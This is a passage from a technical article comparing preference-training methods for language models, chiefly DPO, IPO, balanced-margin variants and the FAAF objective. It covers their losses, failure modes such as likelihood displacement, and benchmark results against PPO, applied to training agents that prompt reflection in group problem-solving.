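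Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). In the notation used so far, its loss is proportional to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

For each label, the DPO loss always falls as the gap between the two log-ratios widens in favour of the preferred reply. IPO instead sets a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalises both larger and smaller gaps. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which corresponds to odds of 148 to 1 if the reference model gives the two replies equal probability. The 95 majority labels have a target of +5 and the five contrary labels have a target of −5, so the best gap is the average over all 100 labels, 4.5. The table gives the best odds for each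 method under the same assumption about the reference model.

| Transcript | Labels | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden | 95 for "carry on", 5 for "ask why" | 6 trillion to 1 for "carry on" | 90 to 1 for "carry on" |
| Conflict visible, agreeing groups | 95 for "carry on" | No limit | 148 to 1 for "carry on" |
| Conflict visible, conflicted groups | 5 for "ask why" | No limit | 148 to 1 for "ask why" |

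IPO restores the KL penalty but leaves the other problems largely unsolved. When the conflict is hidden, the trained model's reply to nearly every group is still to carry on. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that IPO takes the Borda count as its objective, so, like DPO, it ignores how much a reply matters. IPO also limits overconfidence, but the limit doesn't depend on the amount of evidence, because the target is the same for five unanimous labels as for 95.

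Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with three or four possible answers and no prompt. With one comparison for each pair of three answers, DPO put all its probability on the overall winner at every value of $\beta$, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong. DPO also drove the probability of any answer that had never won towards zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be common in real data, where many answers appear only once.

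Among four answers with partly circular preferences, they report that DPO chose an answer that beats one rival 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two, while IPO chose the answer that usually beats all three. This is puzzling because the Borda theorem predicts that, with evenly sampled pairs, DPO would choose the same answer as IPO, which has a Borda count of 0.69, against 0.50 for the answer DPO chose. Uneven sampling or incomplete training may explain the discrepancy.

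IPO showed no clear advantage over DPO when Nath and colleagues trained language models with both methods on the friction data. GPT-4o compared each model's outputs with those of the fine-tuned model from which training began. IPO's overall win rate was 70.1% on DeliData and 83.0% on the simulated Weights Task, against 70.8% and 82.9% for DPO. On transcripts of the original ten groups, DPO led by 89.0% to 82.0%, though the sample was small, with a reported uncertainty of 3 to 4 points on each figure. If unanimous labels were the main cause of DPO's difficulties with friction, IPO should have done noticeably better. Either the runaway margins did little harm over a normal training run, or they did harm that GPT-4o's comparisons did not detect.

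### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO training can also make the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies of it by Shi and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues varied the amount of data to find out why preferred answers can lose probability during training. After one step on a single pair, the preferred answer gained probability and the rejected answer lost it, as the theory predicts. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained, even though it was not in the data. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many preferred answers lost probability. Their explanation is that answers with related meanings share parameters, so lowering the probability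 of one pair's rejected answer can also lower that of another pair's preferred answer.

Friction data look vulnerable to displacement because a preferred intervention and a rejected one often ask about the same card or block in similar words, and a question that suits one group may be the rejected reply for another. But win rates cannot show whether displacement happened to Nath and colleagues' DPO model. Checking would require the preferred interventions' probabilities before and after training.

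Shared wording adds a further problem. A reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Take these two questions:

- "What could be behind the 4 that would prove the rule false?"
- "What could be behind the 4 that would prove the rule true?"

Everything before the last word contributes the same amount to both log-probabilities, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one from the other. The pair trains the model to prefer "false" to "true" once it has begun the question, but doesn't directly train it to begin the question. Training could even make the whole opening less likely without increasing the loss. PPO scores the complete question, so a good score encourages the opening too. Nath and colleagues call this weakness of DPO the longest-common-subsequence problem, citing Pal and colleagues. IPO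 has the same weakness because it subtracts the same log-probabilities.

Pal and colleagues' response was DPO-Positive, which adds a constraint to the loss to protect the probability of the preferred answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, object that such constraints may bias training, and propose a different change. Writing $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, they replace DPO's margin $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$ with

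$$\min(\hat r_w,\ -\alpha\,\hat r_l)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls the emphasis on suppressing the rejected answer. The model now has to raise the preferred answer above its starting probability as well as lower the rejected one.

In the earlier example with the question about the 4, DPO's loss was 0.474 both for log-probabilities of −40 and −41 and for log-probabilities of −50 and −51. With $\alpha = 1$ and the same logistic function, the balanced margin gives a loss of 0.598 for the first pair and 1.171 for the second.

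Sun and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, using the model's own answers, which they ranked by checking the final result. During DPO training, the average implicit reward of the preferred answers fell below zero, so displacement occurred even though the model had written the answers itself. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five sets of competition problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
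|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 35.0% |
| DPO | 41.0% |
| IPO | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 44.4% |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9% |
| Balanced margin | 46.7% |

Displacement hurts DPO, but DPO still improved on the base model on average, although accuracy fell from 23.3% to 6.7% on one of the five sets. The balanced margin's advantage is also smaller with DPO's own logistic loss. It scored 46.7% with a hinge loss, which stops training on a pair once its margin is wide enough, but 44.5% with the logistic loss, about the same as DPO-Positive and ordinary fine-tuning.

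Mathematics is also a favourable setting because a program can check which answer is right. A good friction intervention can be worded in many ways, and making one wording less probable matters little if the probability moves to another good one, but it does harm if the probability moves to a worse response. Sun and colleagues argue that this harm is likely, because a model can make a rejected answer less probable by boosting almost any alternative, but it must get many specific tokens right to make a particular good answer more probable.

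### Answers that nobody compared

When displaced answers lose probability, other answers must gain it, but the DPO loss does not control which ones because it contains log-ratios only for recorded answers. Kim and colleagues prove that if a model minimises the loss, so does any other model that preserves the relative probabilities of the recorded answers, however it distributes the remaining probability.

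Suppose the data compare a question about the 4 with an announced solution, and no recorded reply mentions the 7. IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ fixes the odds between the two recorded replies at 148 to 1, if they began equally likely. These two models fit the data equally well:

| Reply | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the 4 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| Announced solution | 0.7% | 0.1% |
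| Question about the 7 (never compared) | 0% | 85.1% |

The first model would never help a group that had overlooked the 7, and the second would ask about it most of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar three-answer example in an appendix to show that IPO has no unique solution when the data leave out an answer that the reference model could produce.

The original KL-penalised objective does have a unique solution, because its penalty covers every answer the model might write. PPO estimates that penalty on fresh answers, so it can detect when the model drifts towards replies that nobody has compared. DPO cannot, and this is the clearest example of a weakness in learning directly from a fixed set of pairs. PPO's protection is only partial, since its reward model may misjudge a question about the 7. The usual proposal for closing the gap is to collect new comparisons on the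 model's own answers during training.

Taken literally, the theorem would count against every DPO model, because almost any sentence a language model writes is one that no judge has compared. In practice the network generalises from similar sentences, as it did in Kim and colleagues' single-pair experiment. The result for a group therefore depends on whether the data contain anything similar enough to the reply that group needs, and swapping cards cannot add a missing kind of question.

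Nath and colleagues prove that their own objective, the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF), has a unique solution. The proof assumes that the sampling distribution covers every answer the reference model could give. IPO has a unique solution under the same assumption, so the theorem does not show that FAAF handles poor coverage any better. FAAF can also suffer from displacement. At lower values of $\beta$, its implicit rewards rose at first, but the model ended up giving low probability to the preferred interventions.

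### Does DPO discard the context?

Nath and colleagues also offer an explanation that would apply specifically to DPO. Their DPO model was given descriptions of frictive states during training, but they argue that its dependence on context "is effectively canceled in gradient estimates" because the partition function $Z(x)$ from the earlier derivation drops out.

The algebra does not support this. The term that cancels, $\beta\log Z(x)$, adds the same amount to the reward of every reply to a given prompt, so it contains no information about which reply is better. The two implicit rewards that remain still depend on $x$, because they use the probability of each reply given the prompt. The conflicted groups in the 95-to-5 example show this. Once the conflict appears in the transcript, DPO learns to carry on in one context and to ask why in the other.

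The cancellation of shared opening words is separate from the cancellation of $Z(x)$, although Nath and colleagues present the two together. It depends on how similar the two replies are, and it would occur even if $Z(x)$ did not drop out.

FAAF also removes its partition function. The derivation starts with an expression for how strongly people prefer an intervention to leaving the frictive state $\phi$ alone, which contains $\log Z^*(\phi, x)$. It then replaces that term by using the fact that any option is preferred to itself with probability 1/2. Subtracting the expressions for two interventions cancels the remaining terms they share. The final loss contains only differences between log-ratios, calculated once with the description of the frictive state in the input and once without it. If the two interventions start with the same words, the contributions of those words cancel in both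 calculations.

If losing the partition function meant losing the context, FAAF would lose the context too. Elsewhere in the same paper, Nath and colleagues write that the partition function does not depend on the intervention and "can be safely ignored" when looking for the best model.

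## How well does DPO do on fixed benchmarks?

DPO became popular because it did well on fixed benchmarks, in which a model replies to a set list of prompts and a judge or reward model scores each reply. It usually improves a model's scores on these tests, whatever its weaknesses with skewed data. It is less clear whether it improves them as much as PPO does.

### The original tests

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task in which they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large, a small language model, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs. Over 22 training runs with several methods, they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward for any given KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as its reward.

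*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* reports a summarisation test in which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was trained on Reddit posts and GPT-4 compared its summaries with ones people had written. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries about 61% of the time and the PPO model's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

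People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the researchers also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47% of the time when they didn't, because it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With the conciseness question included, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge on 67% of comparisons, and two human judges agreed with each other on 65%. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a judge as another person, but judges disagreed so often that a lead of a few points is weak evidence that either method is better.

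In the third test, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote single replies to user messages from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the dataset's own preferred replies. It did about as well as generating 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Rafailov and colleagues used this best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model. The original paper therefore does not establish how DPO compares with a well-tuned PPO in dialogue.

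### Against a well-tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO had done badly in academic comparisons because researchers had set it up badly. They rescaled PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each reply was, used much larger batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the trained one. On introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 38.6% before any reinforcement learning. PPO lowered this to 18.0% without the changes and raised it to 44.4% with them.

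With the improved setup, PPO also beat DPO in dialogue. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against the fine-tuned model that both methods started from, DPO won 53% of comparisons and lost 16%, while PPO won 58% and lost 13%.

DPO fared much worse when its starting model did not match the preference data. Xu and colleagues wanted a model that put safety before helpfulness, and started from one fine-tuned on general instructions. After DPO, 55.4% of its replies were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe replies from the preference dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both replies were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%, though dropping the pairs of safe replies made the model less helpful.

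The gap was widest on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO solved 22.4% and DPO solved none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO had an advantage because it could run each new program against test cases, while DPO had only recorded examples of correct and incorrect programs. But access to fresh feedback explains only part of the gap, because DPO still solved only 3.2% when Xu and colleagues repeatedly trained it on its own programs, labelled by the same test cases.

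In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more evenly. They trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with each method on the same pairs from each of five preference datasets. The table gives the average difference on 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill, and the range across the five datasets.

| Skill | PPO's score minus DPO's, average | Lowest and highest |
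|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |
| All skills | +0.7 | +0.1 to +1.2 |

PPO had a slightly higher overall average than DPO on every dataset. Its lead in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, in which volunteers often preferred toxic replies. On the other four, DPO was ahead in safety by an average of 0.2 points. PPO's lead in coding is more convincing because it appeared on all five datasets.

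The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before DPO. Three of the datasets lowered the score. DPO seems to change how a model answers more than it changes its factual knowledge. The best data improved truthfulness and instruction-following by more than 8 points each, but no dataset changed factual knowledge by more than about a point.

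### From Reddit posts to news articles

Rafailov and colleagues trained their summarisation models on Reddit posts and also tested them on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. At a slightly higher temperature the figures were 31% and 23%. Both methods did much worse than on Reddit posts, but the reference summaries were different too, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the change from posts to articles alone. Rafailov and colleagues described the result as initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO, and called for a fuller study.

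Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested a different ability: whether DPO's implicit reward can tell which of two existing answers people prefer. They trained a DPO model and a separate reward model on the same pairs, then measured how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. The main experiment used three starting models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training datasets. Lin and colleagues tested each result on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaging the nine combinations of model and training set gives these figures:

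| Source of the score | Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset | Accuracy on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Separate reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% |

On familiar data, DPO's implicit reward and the separate reward model were equally accurate overall, and the separate model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across five settings, including two with more controlled shifts, Lin and colleagues report that DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model by 3% on average and 7% at most. Both methods lost much more accuracy than that when the data changed, about 13 points for DPO and 10 for the separate reward model in the table.

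DPO's shortfall also depended on how the test data differed from the training data. After training on Anthropic's dialogues, the smallest model's implicit reward was right on 64.0% of pairs from Nectar, a dataset of varied prompts and answers, while the separate reward model was right on 68.9%. After training on Chatbot Arena conversations, which are more like Nectar, DPO was ahead by one percentage point. Transcripts of people puzzling over cards or blocks are unlike either training dataset, so a larger shortfall seems more likely there, though Lin and colleagues did not test such data.

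One of the controlled tests repeated the move from Reddit posts to CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and this time DPO did worse. The two results can both be right, because scoring answers and writing them are different tasks. Implicit reward measures how much training changed an answer's probability, while the text a model writes depends on the probability itself. A good reference model can therefore keep the writing good even when the implicit reward is wrong. Here is an invented example with two summaries of a news article and $\beta = 0.1$:

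| Summary | Log-probability, trained model | Log-probability, reference model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −39 | −38 | −0.1 |
| Inaccurate | −44 | −45 | +0.1 |

The implicit reward ranks the inaccurate summary higher, so this pair would count as an error in Lin and colleagues' test. But the trained model is still 148 times as likely to write the accurate summary as the inaccurate one. That ratio was about 1,100 before training, so training has made the model worse, though a judge who read its summaries would rarely notice.

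The summaries a PPO-trained model writes also depend on how PPO was tuned and on how its reward model scores new summaries, and ranking tests measure neither. Rafailov and colleagues' comparison of the two trained models therefore reflects everything that went into training them, not just the quality of their rewards.

Ranking errors affect a model's answers when developers use DPO's implicit reward to label new training pairs. Lin and colleagues showed this with a 2-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. One round of DPO raised its win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds on the model's own answers raised it to 13.9% when a separate reward model chose the preferred answers, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

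*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rates RLHF's generalisation to out-of-distribution data as strong and says that DPO's implicit reward struggles there. That rating seems too high for reward models that lose 10 points of accuracy on new datasets. Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO with their smaller reward models gained little from training on mathematics prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. An explicit reward model is more robust than DPO's implicit one, but it still needs relevant data.

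### DPO in 2025 and 2026

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, calls DPO the most widely adopted method for learning from preferences. It attributes this to the method's simplicity and low cost, and to the many open datasets of ready-made pairs.

Recent open models often use DPO as one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using it between fine-tuning and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The Olmo team found that stopping DPO early was important for good results, which fits the earlier point that its loss never stops rewarding a wider margin. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which DPO made a model less accurate than it had been after fine-tuning, although the same recipe did not do this to a conventional model. Instella-MoE is a mixture of experts,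 which sends each piece of text through only some of its sub-networks. When the developers switched off two mechanisms that balance the load between these sub-networks, DPO made the answers more helpful without harming the model's reasoning. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to have come from the surrounding training setup and not from the DPO loss.

The Instella team paired reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning written by a model about 50 times smaller. This follows the delta learning hypothesis that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than how good either is. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that a gap alone was not enough. A mixed preference dataset raised a small Qwen model's average score on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points, while five datasets that each drew their answers from a single pair of models raised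 it by an average of 0.6. This may be a concern for the friction data, because GPT-4o wrote both interventions in every pair.

On problems with checkable answers, DPO can make a model more reliable without making it much more capable. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to solve logic problems in a form that software can verify. Its 4-billion-parameter model solved 7,213 problems at least once both before and after DPO. It solved another 25 only after DPO and 8 only before. In the 27-billion-parameter version, however, DPO raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points.

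*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that preference tuning, which includes DPO, "shapes taste well and correctness poorly" and that developers often skip it when training models for checkable reasoning or for work as agents. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose last training stage is reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model.

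No program can grade a friction intervention, so a closer precedent is the treatment of open-ended answers in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe. Its developers chose reinforcement learning with a reward model over DPO for these answers because they wanted to reward what the model currently writes instead of a fixed set of answers. Their choice is a reason to doubt DPO for group work, but it is not a controlled comparison. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) also reports that the ranking of methods can reverse as models get larger.

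### What a fixed benchmark leaves out

Three benchmarks are common in recent work on DPO. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) describes AlpacaEval 2 as a set of 805 instructions, Arena-Hard as 500 technical queries, and MT-Bench as 80 dialogues with two questions each. In the first two, a language model compares each answer with a stored answer from a version of GPT-4. In MT-Bench, a language model scores each answer from 1 to 10.

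These scores depend on the judge as well as the model. AlpacaEval 2 reports a separate win rate that controls for length because, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains, a judge's bias towards long answers lets models score well by writing more. MT-Bench does not separate good models well. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, found that models with high MT-Bench scores had little room to improve. The variant beat DPO by 13.7 points on Arena-Hard with one 7-billion-parameter model, so even where DPO helps, it may not make full use of its data.

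Preference training can improve scores on one benchmark and lower them on another. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-tested published 8-billion-parameter models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every preference-trained model, including the DPO one, scored below the model that had only been fine-tuned. Preference training had helped on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and the researchers then used those two as their main tests. This makes their results easier to compare with earlier work but leaves the disagreement between benchmarks unexplained.

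A better judge would not remove the main limitation for group work. A fixed benchmark estimates

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{B},\ y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the benchmark's set of prompts and $s(x,y)$ is the score for reply $y$. The prompts stay the same whichever model $\pi$ takes the test. In a conversation, the reply helps to determine the next prompt:

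$$x_{t+1} = (x_t,\ y_t,\ u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ is the model's reply and $u_t$ is what the collaborators say in response. A fixed benchmark has no data on $u_t$. A longer history does not help, because it records a conversation that the model did not influence. Even in MT-Bench, the second question is the same whether the first answer was clear or confusing.

Suppose one agent asks Ana and Ben what could be on the back of the 4 that would break the rule, and another asks them what could be on the back of each card that would break it. A judge might prefer the first question because it addresses their open disagreement. Ben then gives up the 4, and they both settle on the A and submit a wrong answer. The second question seems less focused, but it makes them consider the 7. It could also annoy them so much that they ignore it. A judge can guess the outcome, and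 GPT-4o's scores for the friction data include such guesses, but the benchmark ends before Ana and Ben respond, so it doesn't test them.

The win rates Nath and colleagues report for DPO on the friction data are also fixed-benchmark results, so they don't show whether a group that heard the winning interventions would have chosen the right cards.

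## How can a description of people's beliefs be built into the training objective?

The simplest method is to add a written description of the person's beliefs to the prompt. Suppose Ben asks for the 4 in two conversations with identical transcripts, but for different reasons. If one prompt also contains "Ben thinks an even number must have a vowel behind it", and the other "Ben is looking for a vowel that would support the rule", the model can learn to ask a different question in each case. The DPO loss doesn't have to change, because the prompt $x$ can contain any text.

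FAAF also puts the description into the prompt, but Nath and colleagues derive its loss from a game between two policies (models viewed as sources of outputs), one picking the frictive state and the other the intervention. They present FAAF as a form of frictive policy optimisation, which Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy proposed in 2025 for training models to bring people's beliefs together through clarifying questions and discussion. Within that approach, FAAF belongs to a type called friction-based preference pairing.

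### What a training example contains

Each example has four parts: the dialogue $x$, a description of the frictive state $\phi$, a preferred intervention $f_w$ and a rejected one $f_l$. In the Weights Task conversation about whether the blocks go up in tens, $x$ is a transcript with words such as "these" replaced by the names of the blocks, so that a text-only model can identify them. GPT-4o's description $\phi$ covers one participant, P2, who has identified the red and blue blocks as 10 grams each, has guessed 20 for the green one, and is unsure about the yellow and purple ones. The preferred intervention is the suggestion to double-check the purple block, and the rejected one is the suggestion that the increments might be random.

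The description is useful because it collects beliefs that are scattered across a long series of short remarks. But it describes one person's uncertainty, not a contradiction between two people, so it doesn't meet Nath and colleagues' definition of a frictive state. It also omits P2's earlier proposal to double-check the purple block, which the preferred intervention repeats.

GPT-4o wrote the description $\phi$ from the same transcript that the trained model reads. The description can therefore make evidence in the transcript explicit, but it can only be a guess where nobody expressed a belief, as with Ben's unexplained 4.

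### A game between two policies

FAAF starts from this objective:

$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\ \max_{\pi_f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{P}(f \succ \phi \mid x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_f \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid \phi, x\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x\big]\Big]$$

The average covers dialogues $x$, frictive states $\phi$ drawn from the frictive-state policy $\pi_\phi$, and interventions $f$ drawn from the intervention policy $\pi_f$, which takes both $x$ and $\phi$ as input. The term $\mathcal{P}(f \succ \phi \mid x)$ is the probability that an expert annotator would prefer making the intervention to leaving the frictive state as it is. Training adjusts $\pi_f$ to raise this probability and $\pi_\phi$ to lower it. Both KL terms discourage drift from the reference model. The second has a plus sign because $\pi_\phi$ minimises the objective, so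 drift must increase it.

The opposition is meant to make the agent robust, because an agent that can help with the states where interventions do the least good should also be able to help with easier ones.

### From the game to the loss

The derivation begins with the inner maximum. If $\phi$ is fixed, the problem is the one behind DPO, with a preference probability in place of the reward. Its solution has the same form:

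$$\pi_f^*(f \mid \phi, x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f \mid \phi, x)\,\exp\big(\mathcal{P}(f \succ \phi \mid x)/\beta\big)}{Z^*(\phi, x)}$$

Here $Z^*(\phi,x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $\mathcal{P}$ lies between 0 and 1, two interventions that start out equally likely can end up with odds of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ to 1, a limit that DPO's rewards do not impose.

With the best intervention policy in place, the first two terms of the objective reduce to $\beta \log Z^*(\phi,x)$. The frictive-state policy must then minimise the average of that quantity plus its own KL penalty, and the solution is

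$$\pi_\phi^*(\phi \mid x) \propto \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\phi \mid x)}{Z^*(\phi, x)}$$

Nath and colleagues' appendix raises $Z^*$ to the power $-1$, $-\beta$ and $-1/\beta$ at different points, although the minimisation gives $-1$. This inconsistency does not affect the final loss, which never uses the formula in a calculation.

In the formula, $Z^*$ is large when people would welcome an intervention, so the best frictive-state policy gives more weight to states in which they would not. Take two states that the reference model finds equally likely. In one, Ben wants the 4, and annotators prefer any intervention to silence 90% of the time. In the other, two players disagree about whether the puzzle is fun, and annotators are split 50–50. The policy would pick the harmless disagreement about 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 51% of the time at $\beta = 10$. Nath and colleagues intend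 this policy to find the most important tensions in a dialogue, but a low preference for intervening can mean either that a conflict is hard to resolve or that it isn't worth resolving.

The next step is to compare two interventions. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi_f^*$ gives

$$\mathcal{P}(f \succ \phi \mid x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_f^*(f \mid \phi, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f \mid \phi, x)} + \beta \log Z^*(\phi, x)$$

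Subtracting this expression for $f_l$ from the one for $f_w$ removes $\beta\log Z^*$ and leaves $\beta$ times a difference of two log-ratios. Nath and colleagues do not stop there. By a longer route, they arrive at an expression with two such differences:

$$\mathcal{P}(f_w \succ \phi \mid x) - \mathcal{P}(f_l \succ \phi \mid x) = \beta\,(R + R')$$

With the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of both optimal policies, the margins are

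$$R = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_w \mid \phi, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_w \mid \phi, x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_l \mid \phi, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_l \mid \phi, x)}, \qquad R' = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_l \mid x)}$$

So $R$ is the margin when the model reads the dialogue and the description, and $R'$ is the margin when it reads the dialogue alone. Finally, Nath and colleagues set the left-hand side to 1 for every recorded pair and penalise the squared error:

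$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FAAF}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,\phi,\,f_w,\,f_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \big(1 - \beta\,(R + R')\big)^2$$

A single network serves as both policies, so developers train and store only one network. However, each pair needs twice as many probability calculations as in DPO, because the network has to score both interventions with and without the description.

### One pair at β = 10

The purple-block pair can serve as an example. The log-probabilities below are invented.

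| Intervention | Input | Trained model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check the purple block | Dialogue and description | −40.00 | −40.03 | +0.03 |
| Increments may be random | Dialogue and description | −42.01 | −42.00 | −0.01 |
| Double-check the purple block | Dialogue alone | −44.00 | −44.01 | +0.01 |
| Increments may be random | Dialogue alone | −45.01 | −45.00 | −0.01 |

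The first two rows give $R = 0.04$ and the last two give $R' = 0.02$. Their sum is 0.06, so the loss is $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$. Before training, both margins were zero and the loss was 1. The loss reaches zero when the margins sum to 0.1 and returns to 1 when they sum to 0.2.

In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath and colleagues write the loss with a different target, $\big(\tfrac{1}{2\beta} - (R+R')\big)^2$. The factor of 2 gives FAAF the same target as IPO, $1/(2\beta)$, but the original loss at $\beta = 10$ is now minimised at the same point as the later one at $\beta = 5$. The next table applies four losses to the purple-block pair, all at $\beta = 10$ and with the description in the prompt. Loss values are not comparable between rows.

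| Method | Loss for one pair | Lowest when | Value here | Effect of the next training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta R)$ | $R$ grows without limit | 0.513 | Widens $R$ |
| IPO | $\big(R - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $R = 0.05$ | 0.0001 | Widens $R$ |
| FAAF, original | $\big(1 - \beta(R+R')\big)^2$ | $R + R' = 0.1$ | 0.16 | Widens both margins |
| FAAF, later version | $\big(\tfrac{1}{2\beta} - (R+R')\big)^2$ | $R + R' = 0.05$ | 0.0001 | Narrows both margins |

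All four losses use the same log-ratios. FAAF and IPO both use a squared error with a finite target, so unlike DPO, they don't keep rewarding a wider gap. $R'$ is the only term in FAAF that IPO lacks. Nath and colleagues point out that without it, the later version is exactly IPO with the description in the prompt.

The targets look surprisingly small. Nath and colleagues found that the trained model soon degraded at $\beta$ of 5 or lower, so $\beta$ has to be above 5, which puts the combined target below 0.2. Even if $R$ supplied all of that margin, the odds between the two interventions would change by a factor of only 1.22. A model changed so little should write much the same interventions as its reference, yet GPT-4o preferred FAAF's outputs to the reference model's in most comparisons. This may be because the code averages log-probabilities over tokens. A preferred DeliData intervention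 has 24 tokens on average, so a margin of 0.1 per token would add up to about 2.4, or odds of 11 to 1. If averaging isn't the explanation, most of the improvement must come from how training on these pairs changes the probability of other sentences.

### Where the second margin comes from

Subtracting the two preference formulas gives only $R$. To obtain $R'$, Nath and colleagues first replace $\log Z^*$, using the fact that any option is preferred to itself with probability 1/2. This introduces the term $\pi_f^*(\phi \mid \phi, x)$, the intervention policy's probability of producing the frictive state again when it already has the description. The term is the same for both interventions in a pair, so subtraction would cancel it if it were left unchanged.

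They rewrite it with a lemma that holds, they claim, for both the optimal policy and the reference model:

$$\pi(\phi \mid \phi, x) = \frac{\pi(\phi \mid x)}{\pi(f \mid x)}$$

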